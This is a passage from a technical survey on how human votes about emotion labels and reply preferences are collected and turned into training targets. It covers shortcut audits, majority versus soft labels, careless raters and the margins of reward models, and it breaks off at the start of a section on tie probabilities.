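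For the test set, Lian and colleagues hired five raters who had passed a qualification test and randomly assigned three of them to each of 1,000 new pairs. They kept the 380 pairs with a consensus, then removed the one tie among them, leaving 379. They call these majority labels, but "consensus" probably means that all three raters agreed, as in *EmoPrefer*, because two of three would normally agree on far more than 38% of pairs.

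This test set measures whether a model picks the description that everyone preferred. It excludes the 620 pairs without a consensus, so it can't show whether the model is overconfident when people disagree.

Of the untrained baselines, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 78.7 and Qwen2.5-VL 76.8, while the four older models scored between 36.1 and 41.3. Two of the older models both scored 36.76 in weighted F1 and 53.03% in accuracy, which is exactly what a model gets by always choosing the same position. Lian and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that human preferences are closely tied to the cues in the video, but the audit of the training data gives reasons to doubt this.

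### The shortcut audit

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could predict the preferred description without the video or even the text of the descriptions. They used the 1,625 single-vote pairs that weren't ties. Seven systems wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different systems.

Yang and colleagues' simplest predictors, or probes, were logistic regressions. One used only the lengths of the two descriptions, another used only the names of the systems that wrote them, and a third used both. They compared these probes with judges, which are models trained to predict the preferred description. One judge, with 7 billion parameters, received only the two descriptions. Another, of the same size, also received the audio and 12 frames of the video.

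The table shows weighted F1 on all the pairs and on two subsets. In the first subset, the two descriptions differ in length by less than 15%. In the second, the rater chose the description from the system that wins less often.

| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar length (310) | Rater chose the system that wins less often (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| System only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
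| Length and system | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained audio-visual judge | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The probe using length and system scored 65.8 and the audio-visual judge scored 66.8, with largely overlapping 95% intervals (63.2–68.2 and 64.4–69.1). The system alone gives 65.5, so length adds little once the system is known. When Yang and colleagues randomly reassigned the system names, the probe that relied on them fell to 47.3.

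The judges weren't told which system wrote each description, but they could work it out. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of the seven systems had written a description. The systems' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and choosing the description from the system with the higher win rate matches the rater's choice on 66% of pairs.

The trained judges seem to have learned something close to this rule. Yang and colleagues report that judges still followed it 63–80% of the time on the 552 pairs where the rater's choice contradicts it. The text judge followed it on 79.7% of these pairs and the 12-frame audio-visual judge on 73.0%. An untrained Qwen2.5-Omni followed it on 64%, so a model can favor the same style as the raters without being trained on their votes.

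Yang and colleagues then tried to separate content from style. They trained a reward model that gives each description three scores and adds them up:

r = r_content + r_length + r_system.

Training fits the sum of the three scores to the preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An extra penalty pushes r_content's correlation with description length and system win rate towards zero, so that the other two scores capture those cues. After training, only r_content is used to choose between descriptions. The text version scored 50.5, compared with 61.3 for a model trained without the penalty, and the audio-visual version scored 46.2, compared with 58.2. The audio-visual version scored 58.4 on the 552 pairs where raters chose the system with the lower win rate, but only because it tended to favour such systems across all pairs.

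Access to the video made no detectable difference to accuracy. Of the 310 pairs of similar length, only the text judge was right on 38 and only the audio-visual judge was right on 37. Yang and colleagues note that a test of this size cannot prove that the two judges are equivalent.

The results show that a model can reach the current scores without checking either description against the video, but not that human preferences are merely stylistic or that the descriptions carry no emotional information. A system with a distinctive style may also write more accurate descriptions, in which case removing the style removes some of the real quality. The results also apply only to these data and judges, and stronger models or new labels might reveal more.

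Each label in the second set is a single vote, which is another reason for caution. In *EmoPrefer*, two raters agreed on 69% of the pairs without ties. If the raters of the second set are similar, another person would score only about 69 against these labels. The trained judges already score 66 or 67, so watching the video could raise their scores very little. Some of the 552 contrary labels are probably also minority votes, and a judge that perfectly predicted the majority's choice would disagree with those.

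The identities of the systems that wrote the two descriptions predict a rater's choice almost as well as another rater's choice does. This is worrying because a reward model trained on such data could learn to reward one system's style, and a model trained with it would then learn to imitate that style.

The unanimous set doesn't solve this problem. A probe that used only length and another that used only the system's name each scored 79.7 on its 563 pairs, while the best untrained judge scored 67.21. The set has two sources of descriptions, and only one pair has descriptions of similar length, so researchers can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the source. Requiring unanimity may even strengthen these cues, because it favours pairs on which an obvious difference swayed all three raters.

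Yang and colleagues recommend four fixes:

- Balance the pairs so that, whenever two systems meet, each wins equally often.
- Control the length of the descriptions strictly.
- Report separate scores for pairs on which raters went against a system's usual record, and for each pairing of systems.
- Use the consensus of several raters instead of a single vote.

The first and last fixes suit a benchmark better than a reward model. If people prefer one system's descriptions 79% of the time because they are more accurate, a dataset in which that system wins half the time no longer reflects their preferences. If consensus means discarding contested pairs, the labels become less noisy, but this also produces the exaggerated margins described above. Collecting several votes and keeping all of them would reduce the noise without exaggerating the margins.

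### Preference pairs that models write

Many emotional chatbots learn from comparisons in which people play a much smaller part. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for an AI companion on replies that a language model both wrote and graded. A language model first selected conversations that called for empathy from a human-annotated set. Gemini 2.5 Pro then inferred what the user was like and what they needed, and wrote five replies with grades from 1 to 5. The person who had annotated the conversation checked the results.

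Next, the model rewrote replies graded 3 or lower until it had a final "golden" reply. It left those graded 4 or 5 unchanged, because attempts to improve them had sometimes made them worse. Zhang and colleagues then paired the golden reply with the lower-graded ones.

Zhang and colleagues did not ask outside raters to evaluate the replies because, they argue, the raters would judge by their own preferences instead of the user's. A reply that a more expressive user would welcome might seem intrusive to a reserved one. This is a good argument for a companion that knows its user, since strangers' votes may be a poor guide to what one person needs. But the approach replaces disagreement between people with a model's inference about one person, which a single annotator checks.

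This process doesn't record human disagreement about a particular pair, because nobody collects a second opinion on it. It can record differences between users, because the preferred reply may change with the conversation. But every pair contains a polished reply and one with a lower grade, so the reward model gets few examples where people would disagree about which of two good replies is better.

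The golden replies were also usually longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model could identify many of them by length alone. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a reward model that outputs a single score, and it chose the preferred reply on 98% of the test pairs. But a chatbot trained with that reward model soon learned to write replies of the maximum allowed length. The team checked replies by hand and found that longer ones were often better, but the reward model had relied on length far too much.

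A second reward model, trained on the same preference data, reasons in words before choosing a reply and avoided this runaway growth. It was right on 93.3% of the test pairs but on only 69.0% when a different model, Kimi-K2, wrote the replies. Its accuracy may have dropped because it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the original replies, or because the new pairs were harder.

In *EchoChat*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied even more heavily on models. They sampled 50,000 synthetic spoken messages, balanced across six emotions, and had the language model DeepSeek write replies at set quality levels. Level 0 replies are harmful or dismissive, level 2 replies are generic, and level 5 replies fully meet the person's needs. They also had a speech synthesiser read some replies in an unsuitable tone, such as an excited voice for someone who is upset. This gave them about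 200,000 training examples.

Their reward model learns to predict the quality level from 0 to 5 and whether the tone is suitable. Wang and colleagues describe no human votes on these examples, so the label is essentially the instruction that DeepSeek received. If half of all listeners would find a level 3 reply more comforting than a level 4 reply, the data would not show it. The reward model can still learn to avoid dismissive replies and absurd tones of voice, which most people would probably agree are bad. But it has no basis for estimating how many people would prefer one decent reply to another.

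The accompanying benchmark also required unanimous agreement. Professional actors performed 1,000 utterances, re-recording them if necessary until all three reviewers agreed that each conveyed the intended emotion. The benchmark includes sarcasm and shifting emotions, but no clips whose intended emotion is in dispute.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* shows that collecting human judgments for this purpose is feasible. Several language models replied at the same point in conversations between people and an emotional-support system, and raters compared the anonymized replies in random order. This produced 2,800 preference pairs. The final labels record only the majority's choice, although the original data contained the raters' disagreement.

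### Choices when collecting comparisons

If the form has no tie option, raters who see no difference must choose arbitrarily, and the resulting near-even vote looks like real disagreement. A tie option prevents this, although raters agree less about ties than about clear preferences. Separate answers for "both fit", "neither fits" and "I can't tell" would help, since each has a different implication for the reward. Developers should also keep the ties in the data.

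Ties can be informative even in a simple model. To rank systems that describe emotions, Lian and colleagues give each system i a positive strength θ_i and extend the Bradley–Terry model as follows:

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j + β) and P(tie) = β / (θ_i + θ_j + β),

where β controls how common ties are. This makes use of every vote, but the probability of a tie depends only on the sum of the two strengths. Systems with strengths of 1 and 1 would tie as often as systems with strengths of 1.9 and 0.1, although evenly matched systems should presumably tie more often.

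A strength scale records how much a rater prefers one output. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares two general chatbot datasets. In PRISM, users score every reply from 1 to 100, so researchers can order all the replies and estimate the size of each preference. In Community Alignment, users only pick the best of four replies, which gives three of the six possible pairwise comparisons but does not show how the other three replies rank against each other.

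Asking one rater how strongly they prefer a reply can't replace asking more raters. One person's slight preference for reply A doesn't mean that 60% of people would choose it, because everyone might share that slight preference and choose A. In another case, seven raters may strongly prefer A and three may just as strongly prefer B. Distinguishing these cases requires several raters and a strength rating from each.

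The number of raters to use depends on the purpose. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed vote shares for general preference data, so it required at least two judgments per comparison. In one of its datasets, most comparisons had only one human label, so only a small subset was usable. For another dataset, the votes came from several reward models. Such votes are cheap, but they measure disagreement between models, which may be only weakly related to disagreement between people.

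With a budget of 3,000 votes, a developer could label 3,000 pairs once or 300 pairs ten times. Labeling each pair once covers more situations and, across many pairs, preserves the overall vote frequencies, while repeated votes show which pairs people disagree on. A reasonable compromise is to use mostly single votes for training and set aside a smaller group of pairs, with ten or more votes each, for testing calibration.

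Hiding the systems' names isn't enough to remove the effect of their style, as the word-frequency classifier's 99.5% accuracy shows. Drawing both outputs from the same system is more effective. Community Alignment samples all four replies from a single Llama model, using a method that makes them more diverse. In PRISM, the first replies come from a pool of 21 models, but the model whose reply wins then writes all the candidates for the rest of the conversation.

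*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) also used one model, GPT-4o, to write both replies, asking for a more and a less empathetic version with comparable practical content. This controls for the source and the advice, but the instructions create two recognisable styles. Participants rated single replies from 1 to 5, and nobody rated both replies in a pair, so we can't tell from the data how many people would prefer one reply to the other.

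Length is easier to control. In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited emotional-support replies to 15 words when comparing two systems, and people preferred the new system's replies 75.3% of the time. Extra length can't explain much of that preference, but the result applies only to very short replies, and someone in distress may reasonably want more than 15 words. Collecting pairs of similar length, at several lengths, would control for length without limiting the results to short replies.

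Developers should release every vote with an anonymous identifier for the rater. Others can turn individual votes into majority labels or apply a unanimity filter, but they can't recover the votes from the filtered labels. MER 2026 collected about 3,000 votes for its test set and kept pairs accounting for 1,137 of them. Researchers could use the remaining votes to test directly whether a model is less confident when people disagree about an emotion.

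## Turning rater votes into training targets

Developers who have kept every vote can reduce the votes on each item to one answer, train on the proportion of votes for each answer, or train on each vote separately. This choice largely determines how confident the model becomes about items that raters disagree on. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which output a probability for each answer, but the same choice arises with pairwise comparisons.

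### Targets for the 5–3–2 clip

Five raters labelled the clip angry, three sad and two neutral. Suppose the form also offered "happy", which nobody chose. The table shows the classifier's training target under each method.

| Method | Angry | Sad | Neutral | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the most votes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with more than half the votes | clip discarded | – | – | – |
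| Uniform label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Vote shares | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Smoothed vote shares (α = 0.75) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| One example per vote | 5 examples | 3 examples | 2 examples | none |
| Dirichlet distribution (average) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) distinguishes two rules that people call "majority vote." The plurality rule picks the answer with the most votes, which is "angry" here. The majority rule requires more than half the votes. "Angry" has exactly half, so a developer using this rule discards the clip.

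Both rules can discard a lot of data. Across six sets of labels from four English speech collections, Chou found that the majority rule discards 44.6% of clips on average and the plurality rule 17.4%. For the secondary emotions in MSP-Podcast, where raters could choose more than one, the majority rule discards 92%. IEMOCAP had three raters per clip, and *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) reports that on 51% of clips only two of the three raters agreed, and another 25% had no single most common label.

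Chou's alternative, the all-inclusive rule, keeps every clip and every vote, and uses the vote shares as the training target. If the training method needs a single label, the rule uses the emotion with the most votes and breaks ties at random. For scoring, an emotion counts as present if its share exceeds 1/C, where C is the number of emotions on the list. With four emotions the threshold is 0.25, so the clip counts as both angry and sad, but not neutral. Even this rule drops small minorities when it converts shares to yes-or-no answers. *Minority Views Matter* (Chou, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) is a journal article that presents the same rule.

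Uniform label smoothing takes a small amount ε from the winning answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. This keeps a model from becoming completely certain, but it doesn't record how the raters disagreed. This clip would get the same target if all ten raters had called it angry, and "sad", which three raters heard, gets the same 0.025 as "happy".

Smoothing the vote counts instead preserves the difference. Chou uses a formula from earlier work, (v + α) / (n + αC), where v is the number of votes for an answer, n is the total number of votes, and C is the number of possible answers. With α at 0.75, "happy" gets 0.06 and "sad" gets 0.29. The adjustment shrinks as the number of votes grows, which seems right, because zero votes out of a hundred is much better evidence that nobody hears happiness than zero out of ten.

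The confidence row shows the result if the two raters who answered "neutral" were half as sure as the others. Each of their votes counts as half a vote, and the developer divides by the new total of nine. As with the intensity weights in the Hemingway study, the result is no longer a share of raters, so weighting by confidence makes sense mainly if an unsure vote is more likely to be a mistake.

### Distributions over vote shares

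A Dirichlet distribution distinguishes a 5–3–2 vote from a 50–30–20 vote, as do the smoothed shares but none of the other targets. It is a probability distribution over all possible sets of shares, with one parameter per answer. For the 5–3–2 vote, starting with one imaginary vote for each of the four answers and adding the real votes gives parameters of 6, 4, 3 and 1. The average share for "angry" is then 6/14, or 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After a 50–30–20 vote, the average would be 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.05.

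A model can also output the Dirichlet parameters and be trained to maximize the probability of the recorded votes. This requires several votes on at least some clips. If every clip has one vote, the probability of that vote depends only on the average shares, so narrow and wide distributions with the same average fit equally well.

For ratings on a scale, the counterpart is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters and covers the range from 0 to 1. For the clip that five raters gave a valence of 2 and five gave 6, rescaled to that range, the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has both parameters at about 0.63. It is U-shaped, so it records the split, but its peaks are at 1 and 7 instead of 2 and 6. With enough votes, training on the share of raters who chose each of the seven points would be more accurate.

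### Why single votes work as well as vote shares

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. If p is the target probability of each answer and q is the model's probability, the loss on a clip is −Σ p log q, summed over the answers. For a hard label, this reduces to −log q for the labelled answer.

Now suppose the developer enters the clip ten times, once with each rater's vote as a hard label. The total loss is

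−5 log q(angry) − 3 log q(sad) − 2 log q(neutral)
= 10 × [−0.5 log q(angry) − 0.3 log q(sad) − 0.2 log q(neutral)].

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy on the vote shares, so both methods have the same best prediction for the clip, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They differ only in weighting, because adding up a separate loss for each vote makes a clip with ten votes count ten times as much as a clip with one. Dividing each vote's loss by the number of votes on its clip removes that difference.

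Hard labels can preserve disagreement among raters. If the model trains on every vote as a separate hard label, it learns the right share for each emotion. The developer loses that information by replacing the ten votes with the most common label.

If an accurate model outputs the exact vote shares and an overconfident model outputs 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, their losses against the label "angry" are 0.69 and 0.05, so training on that label favours the overconfident model. Training on the vote shares instead favours the accurate model, because the losses are then 1.03 and 1.86.

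Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A and a developer trains on single votes. With cross-entropy or squared error, the average loss is lowest when the model outputs 70%, but with Jensen–Shannon divergence it is lowest at about 82%. Developers who have only a few votes per item should probably stay with cross-entropy.

### How much a few votes can show

If a share p of people prefer reply A, the share observed among n raters has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.7, the standard error is 0.20 with five raters and 0.05 with a hundred. With five raters, the closest possible observed shares are 0.6 and 0.8, and all five raters choose A about 17% of the time.

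A majority of five raters picks B about 16% of the time, which is the sum of the chances of zero, one and two votes for A (0.002 + 0.028 + 0.132). With fifteen raters, the probability falls to 5%.

Like the unanimity filter, majority labels exaggerate agreement, and adding raters makes this worse. With the same 70% split, the majority favours A 84% of the time with five raters and 95% of the time with fifteen. A developer who pays for fifteen votes and keeps only the majority therefore gets a more overconfident model than one who pays for a single vote.

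Majority voting works when the goal is to recover one right answer. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) studied Italian clips in which speakers acted a specified emotion and five listeners voted on it. A single vote matched the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common vote matched it 79.1% of the time. That improvement helps a developer identify what the speaker was trying to convey, but not predict how listeners will hear it.

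### More raters or more clips

For a fixed number of votes, single votes on many clips usually make better training data than repeated votes on a few. Suppose a developer has 1,000 votes to estimate how often people hear anger in a certain kind of clip. The share of people who hear anger averages 0.7 across clips, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One vote on each of 1,000 clips gives a standard error of 0.014, while five votes on each of 200 clips give 0.019. The second error is larger because clips vary and 200 clips are a smaller sample.

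This calculation leaves out the cost of the clips. Recording an actor or finding a suitable podcast excerpt may cost more than several votes, in which case extra raters are a better use of money. Repeated votes are also needed to compare raters with one another or to learn the width of a Dirichlet distribution.

Small numbers of votes matter most when testing a model. For example, a clip's true shares for three emotions might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model might predict exactly those shares. Its Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the observed shares, would be 0 if the observed shares matched the true ones. With five raters, the score would average 0.124, solely because there are so few votes. With a hundred raters, it would average 0.006.

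### Experiments comparing hard and soft targets

Giordano and colleagues' study is closest to the running example. Their collection has 6,902 clips, each with five votes among seven emotions. They trained small classifiers on the outputs of three pretrained speech models, which they left unchanged. Some classifiers learned from the most common vote (the hard label) and others from the vote shares. On the 10% of clips with a tie, the hard label was whichever tied emotion came first in the researchers' list.

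*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) uses images of digits, but it controls for a problem that most comparisons miss. Collecting new votes often changes the majority answer, so a model trained on soft labels may improve because the new labels are more accurate. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 raters, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, with about six raters per image. They then trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. If the soft labels produce better results than the new majority labels, the gain can't come from correcting the majority answer.

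In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) asked whether models are less certain about the texts that people disagree on. They used DynaSent, a dataset in which five raters labelled each sentence positive, negative, neutral or mixed. After balancing the classes, they had about 32,000 sentences for training. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the models' probabilities and of the raters' votes, which is higher when these are more spread out, and computed the rank correlation between the two.

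The table compares majority labels with vote shares. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the votes. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows very large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that people chose. The digit rows show results for the strongest of the three models tested, using only images on which raters disagreed.

| Experiment | Measure | Hard labels | Soft labels |
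|---|---|---|---|
| Giordano and colleagues, Italian speech | Average recall (higher is better) | 0.731 | 0.736 |
| | KL divergence (lower is better) | 1.223 | 0.510 |
| | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.236 | 0.162 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues, handwritten digits | Accuracy | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| | KL divergence | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues, computer-generated digits | Accuracy | 60.7% | 65.1% |
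| | KL divergence | 0.905 | 0.479 |
| Mickus and colleagues, larger models | Correlation with human entropy (higher is better) | 0.121 | 0.200 |
| Mickus and colleagues, smaller models | Correlation with human entropy | 0.127 | 0.140 |

For speech, the choice of target barely changed which emotion the classifier ranked first, but it greatly changed the probabilities. The improvement was greatest on the most contested clips, where the top emotion won outright with only two of the five votes. On these, KL divergence fell from 2.415 with hard labels to 0.696 with soft labels. Some of the overall gain may come from how Giordano and colleagues chose when to stop training. With hard labels, they kept the version with the best validation accuracy, and with soft labels, the version with the lowest cross-entropy against the votes. A classifier can become more overconfident while its accuracy stays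 the same, so this choice favours soft labels on KL divergence.

The new votes changed the majority answer for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the computer-generated ones. On the disputed computer-generated images, the strongest model gained 4.4 points of accuracy from the corrected majority labels and another 4.4 from the soft labels. If the corrected majority labels had not been tested separately, all 8.8 points would have appeared to come from the soft labels. On images without disagreement, KL divergence was about the same for majority labels and soft labels.

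Pavlovic and colleagues also tried counting an "unsure" answer as a full vote and as half a vote. The KL divergences on the disputed computer-generated images were 0.468 and 0.479, respectively, so the weighting hardly mattered. They conclude that about six votes per image are enough to clearly improve calibration, whereas an earlier project had used 50. That seems right, although an experiment with six votes per image doesn't show how much more 50 would have helped.

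The correlations on DynaSent look disappointing beside the large drops in KL divergence. A model can reduce its KL divergence considerably by becoming less confident about everything, but to raise the correlation it has to become less confident specifically about the texts people dispute. Soft labels may therefore correct overall overconfidence more easily than they teach a model which texts those are. Calibrating the model after training could correct some of the overconfidence without soft labels.

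Two features of the DynaSent experiment also lowered the correlations. Five votes give a noisy measure of how much people disagree about a text, so even a perfect model would get a correlation well below 1. Mickus and colleagues also removed every text that any rater had called "mixed", which probably removed many texts with conflicting emotions. The result is therefore weak evidence about clips that express two emotions at once.

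An earlier study also found only slight gains with few raters. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on about 42,000 texts, each with one to five votes, to detect hate speech. Soft labels slightly improved calibration and the match with the votes, but left F1 about the same. The model still often made high-confidence predictions on texts that raters disagreed about.

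They made soft labels by applying a softmax to the vote counts instead of using vote shares, so each target depends only on the difference between the counts. Votes of 1–0, 2–1 and 3–2 all become 0.73, and a 4–1 vote becomes 0.95 instead of 0.80. The softmax keeps a single vote from becoming a target of 1, which is sensible with so little data, but it exaggerates agreement in larger groups. They also trained with Jensen–Shannon divergence. The small gains may reflect these choices as well as the number of raters.

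Chou's comparison of soft and hard labels is the broadest for speech, covering six sets of emotion labels and three rules for selecting the training clips. On the full test sets, soft labels had a higher macro-F1 than hard labels in 17 of the 18 combinations. That scoring allows several emotions to be correct, which favours models that spread their probability across emotions. But soft labels also scored higher in 14 of the 18 combinations on clips with a clear majority, where only the top emotion counts.

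Keeping the disputed clips helped too. Models trained only on clips with a clear majority had an average macro-F1 of 0.355 on the full test sets, compared with 0.417 for models trained on every clip. On the clear test clips alone, including the disputed clips in training barely lowered the score, from 0.408 to 0.405. The gain didn't come only from having more data. When Chou cut the MSP-Podcast training sets to the same size, the set drawn from all clips still scored higher on the full test set, 0.387 against 0.366.

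All these numbers warrant caution, because a comparison of targets can easily mislead if the training settings suit one target better. Chou trained some models on vote shares with cross-entropy and others on the same shares with KL divergence. The two losses differ only by the entropy of the votes, which the model can't change, so they should produce nearly identical models. Yet on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech, macro-F1 was 0.71 with cross-entropy and 0.41 with KL divergence. Some other detail, such as the scaling of the loss, presumably caused this gap, which is about three times as large as the gap between soft and hard labels on the same data.

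### Careless votes

A drawback of soft labels is that they preserve careless votes along with sincere ones. Suppose 10% of votes are random clicks among four emotions. If every attentive rater calls a clip angry, the expected share is 0.925 for "angry" and 0.025 for each of the other three emotions. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 produces the same target. Random clicking therefore makes a model's predictions somewhat underconfident. A majority vote would remove nearly all of the error on this clip, but on the 5–3–2 clip it would also discard five sincere votes.

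Careless labelling does more harm when the errors are systematic. Some MSP-Podcast workers labelled whole batches "happy", and a model trained on their votes would have learned to overestimate how often listeners hear happiness. It is better to identify and remove unreliable raters, then keep all the votes from the rest.

Developers can't identify unreliable raters by disagreement alone, because a rater with a legitimate minority view also disagrees with the others. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of judgments about how attractive images are, each rater scored some images twice. The researchers flagged raters whose repeat scores differed unusually widely from their first, or who gave nearly every image the same score. These and other checks reduced the number of raters from 145 to 129.

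In *PhyGround* (2026), people judged whether generated videos obey the laws of physics. The researchers checked raters for several signs of carelessness, including constant scores, identical answers to every question about a video, scores far from other raters' and abnormal behaviour on the rating platform. They removed a rater only if several signs appeared at once, which left 352 of 459. Requiring more than one sign protects people who are merely unusual, though a rater's distance from the group still counts against them.

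A strict consistency test could still remove many sincere raters. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's preferences between texts after they had chosen, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that many ordinary preferences are weakly held, though it doesn't mean the original choices were random.

Filtering out raters can change the labels considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of the kind used to train chatbots from human feedback. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that many recorded answers aren't genuine preferences, and that developers should check whether they are before deciding how to combine them.

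The 18.6% figure undermines the idea that majority labels are safe from unreliable raters, but it doesn't show that the labels after filtering are correct. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities, so the result should be compared with random removal of the same number of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues do report that the inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction, which random removal wouldn't explain. For emotion labels, developers should at least report results with and without the filter and check whether it removes some groups of people more than others.

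### Rater reliability models

A developer can estimate how reliable each rater is instead of removing raters. The best-known method, the Dawid–Skene model, dates from 1979. It first guesses each item's true label, usually from the votes. It then uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each answer for each true label, revises the guesses using those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. More reliable raters get more weight. For example, on a question with two answers, one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

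The method assumes that each item has one true label, but an ambiguous clip may not have one. Suppose all ten raters are right 60% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other three emotions. The 5–3–2 vote then gives a 94% probability that the true label is "angry". This is an estimate of the chance that "angry" is correct, not the share of people who hear anger, so using it as a soft label would produce an overconfident model. Reliability models are more useful here for finding raters whose answers are unrelated to anyone else's.

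### Models of individual raters

A model can also learn to predict what each rater would answer, which avoids deciding whose view is correct. Chou tested this on IEMOCAP with four emotions. Five networks each learned from one rater's answers, and two more learned from the group's hard and soft labels. A final layer combined what all seven had learned.

One rater chose "neutral" in 8% of the answers used for training and another in 70%, although the raters hadn't all labelled the same clips. The combined model had an average recall of 0.615 on clips with a majority label, compared with 0.575 for the network trained on hard labels and 0.571 for the one trained on soft labels. Combining only those two networks gave 0.586, so including the individual raters added about 0.03. Since the test used majority labels, it doesn't show whether the combined model predicts disagreement better.

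Khurana and colleagues predicted disagreement directly by modelling individual raters. They selected raters who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts, trained a small network for each one, and combined the predictions into an estimated distribution of votes. When the main model's probabilities were far from this estimate, the system gave no answer. For hate speech, this approach did about as well as existing methods for deciding when to abstain.

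Both methods need many labels from each rater. The least active rater in Chou's experiment had labelled 422 usable clips, and that rater's network had an average recall of only 0.376, compared with 0.25 for guessing. If most people in a crowdsourced dataset label a few dozen clips, a developer can't train a separate network for each person but could still group raters who answer alike.

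## Training a single-score reward model on split votes

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can represent a split vote only through the margin between scores, so how confident the model becomes depends largely on the training target.

### How each target changes the margin

Let m be the margin and t the target for reply A, such as the share of raters who chose it. The loss on the pair is

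L(m) = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m),

and its slope is σ(m) − t. Training therefore widens the margin while the predicted share, σ(m), is below the target, and narrows it if the prediction is too high. The loss is lowest where the two are equal, at

m = ln(t / (1 − t)).

With the 7-to-3 vote, t is 0.7 and the best margin is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The majority label sets t to 1, which makes the slope of the loss σ(m) − 1. This is negative at every finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. The table compares the loss on the majority label with the average loss over the ten raters' votes.

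| Margin | Predicted share for A | Loss on the majority label | Average loss over ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.51 |

At a margin of 3, the model ranks the replies correctly but predicts the votes worse than a model that gives every pair 50%. The three raters who chose B each add 3.05 to the loss, which is nearly all of it.

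In practice, margins stay finite because developers stop training and because the model can't tell every pair apart. If it treats many 70–30 pairs alike, it learns the log-odds of their majority labels, which gives a margin of about 1.6 with five raters per pair and 2.9 with fifteen. Training on single votes avoids this bias, but a large model that memorises individual pairs will still keep widening their margins, because each vote is also a target of 1.

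Using vote shares as targets avoids this on any pair with at least one dissenting vote. A 3–0 vote still has a target of 1, so small unanimous votes need the count smoothing that Chou used for emotion labels. With α at 0.75, the target for a 3–0 vote becomes 0.83 (a best margin of 1.6), and the target for a 10–0 vote becomes 0.93 (a best margin of 2.7).

Uniform smoothing also makes the best margin finite, but the same for every pair. If the losing reply always gets a share of 0.1, the best margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for both a 6–4 vote and a 10–0 vote. Soft labels give each pair the right target margin, but a model may not reach it on new pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every vote still failed to identify split votes.

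### Split votes and ties

If the developer records each tie as half a vote for A, soft labels can't distinguish a 5–5 vote from one where every annotator chose a tie, because both have a target of 0.5 and a best margin of 0.

Suppose a chatbot can reply with only sympathy (A), only advice (B), or some of each (C). Half of the people rank the replies A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, so the reward model gives all three replies the same score. A chatbot trained on these scores gets no more reward for C than for A or B, even though C is the only reply that nobody ranks last.

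Without a tie option on the form, even the raw votes look the same, but asking the same raters again can separate the two cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) contains a simple identity for this:

P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater changes their answer) = τ/2.

Here τ is the variance between raters in their average answer, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. If everyone chooses at random, two raters disagree half the time and a rater changes their answer half the time, so the gap is 0. If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, two raters still disagree half the time but nobody changes their answer, so the gap is 0.5. Most pairs would fall in between. The repeat has to be a fresh judgment, since a rater who repeats a remembered answer will appear to have a firm preference.

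Repeat votes solve the problem in the data, but a reward model with one score per reply still has nowhere to put τ.

### Models with a separate probability for ties

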